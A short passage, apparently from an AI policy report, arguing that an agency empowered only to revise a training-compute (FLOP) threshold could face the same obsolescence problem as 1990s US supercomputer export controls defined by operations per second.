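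The power to change a threshold's number may still be too narrow. In the 1990s, US export controls defined a supercomputer by how many millions of theoretical operations it could perform per second. The Clinton administration had to raise the limit repeatedly as ordinary computers got faster. Eventually the unit became obsolete, and the Institute judged that the controls were ineffective at best for several years. An agency that could revise only a FLOP threshold would face the same problem if training compute stopped being a useful guide to what models can do.
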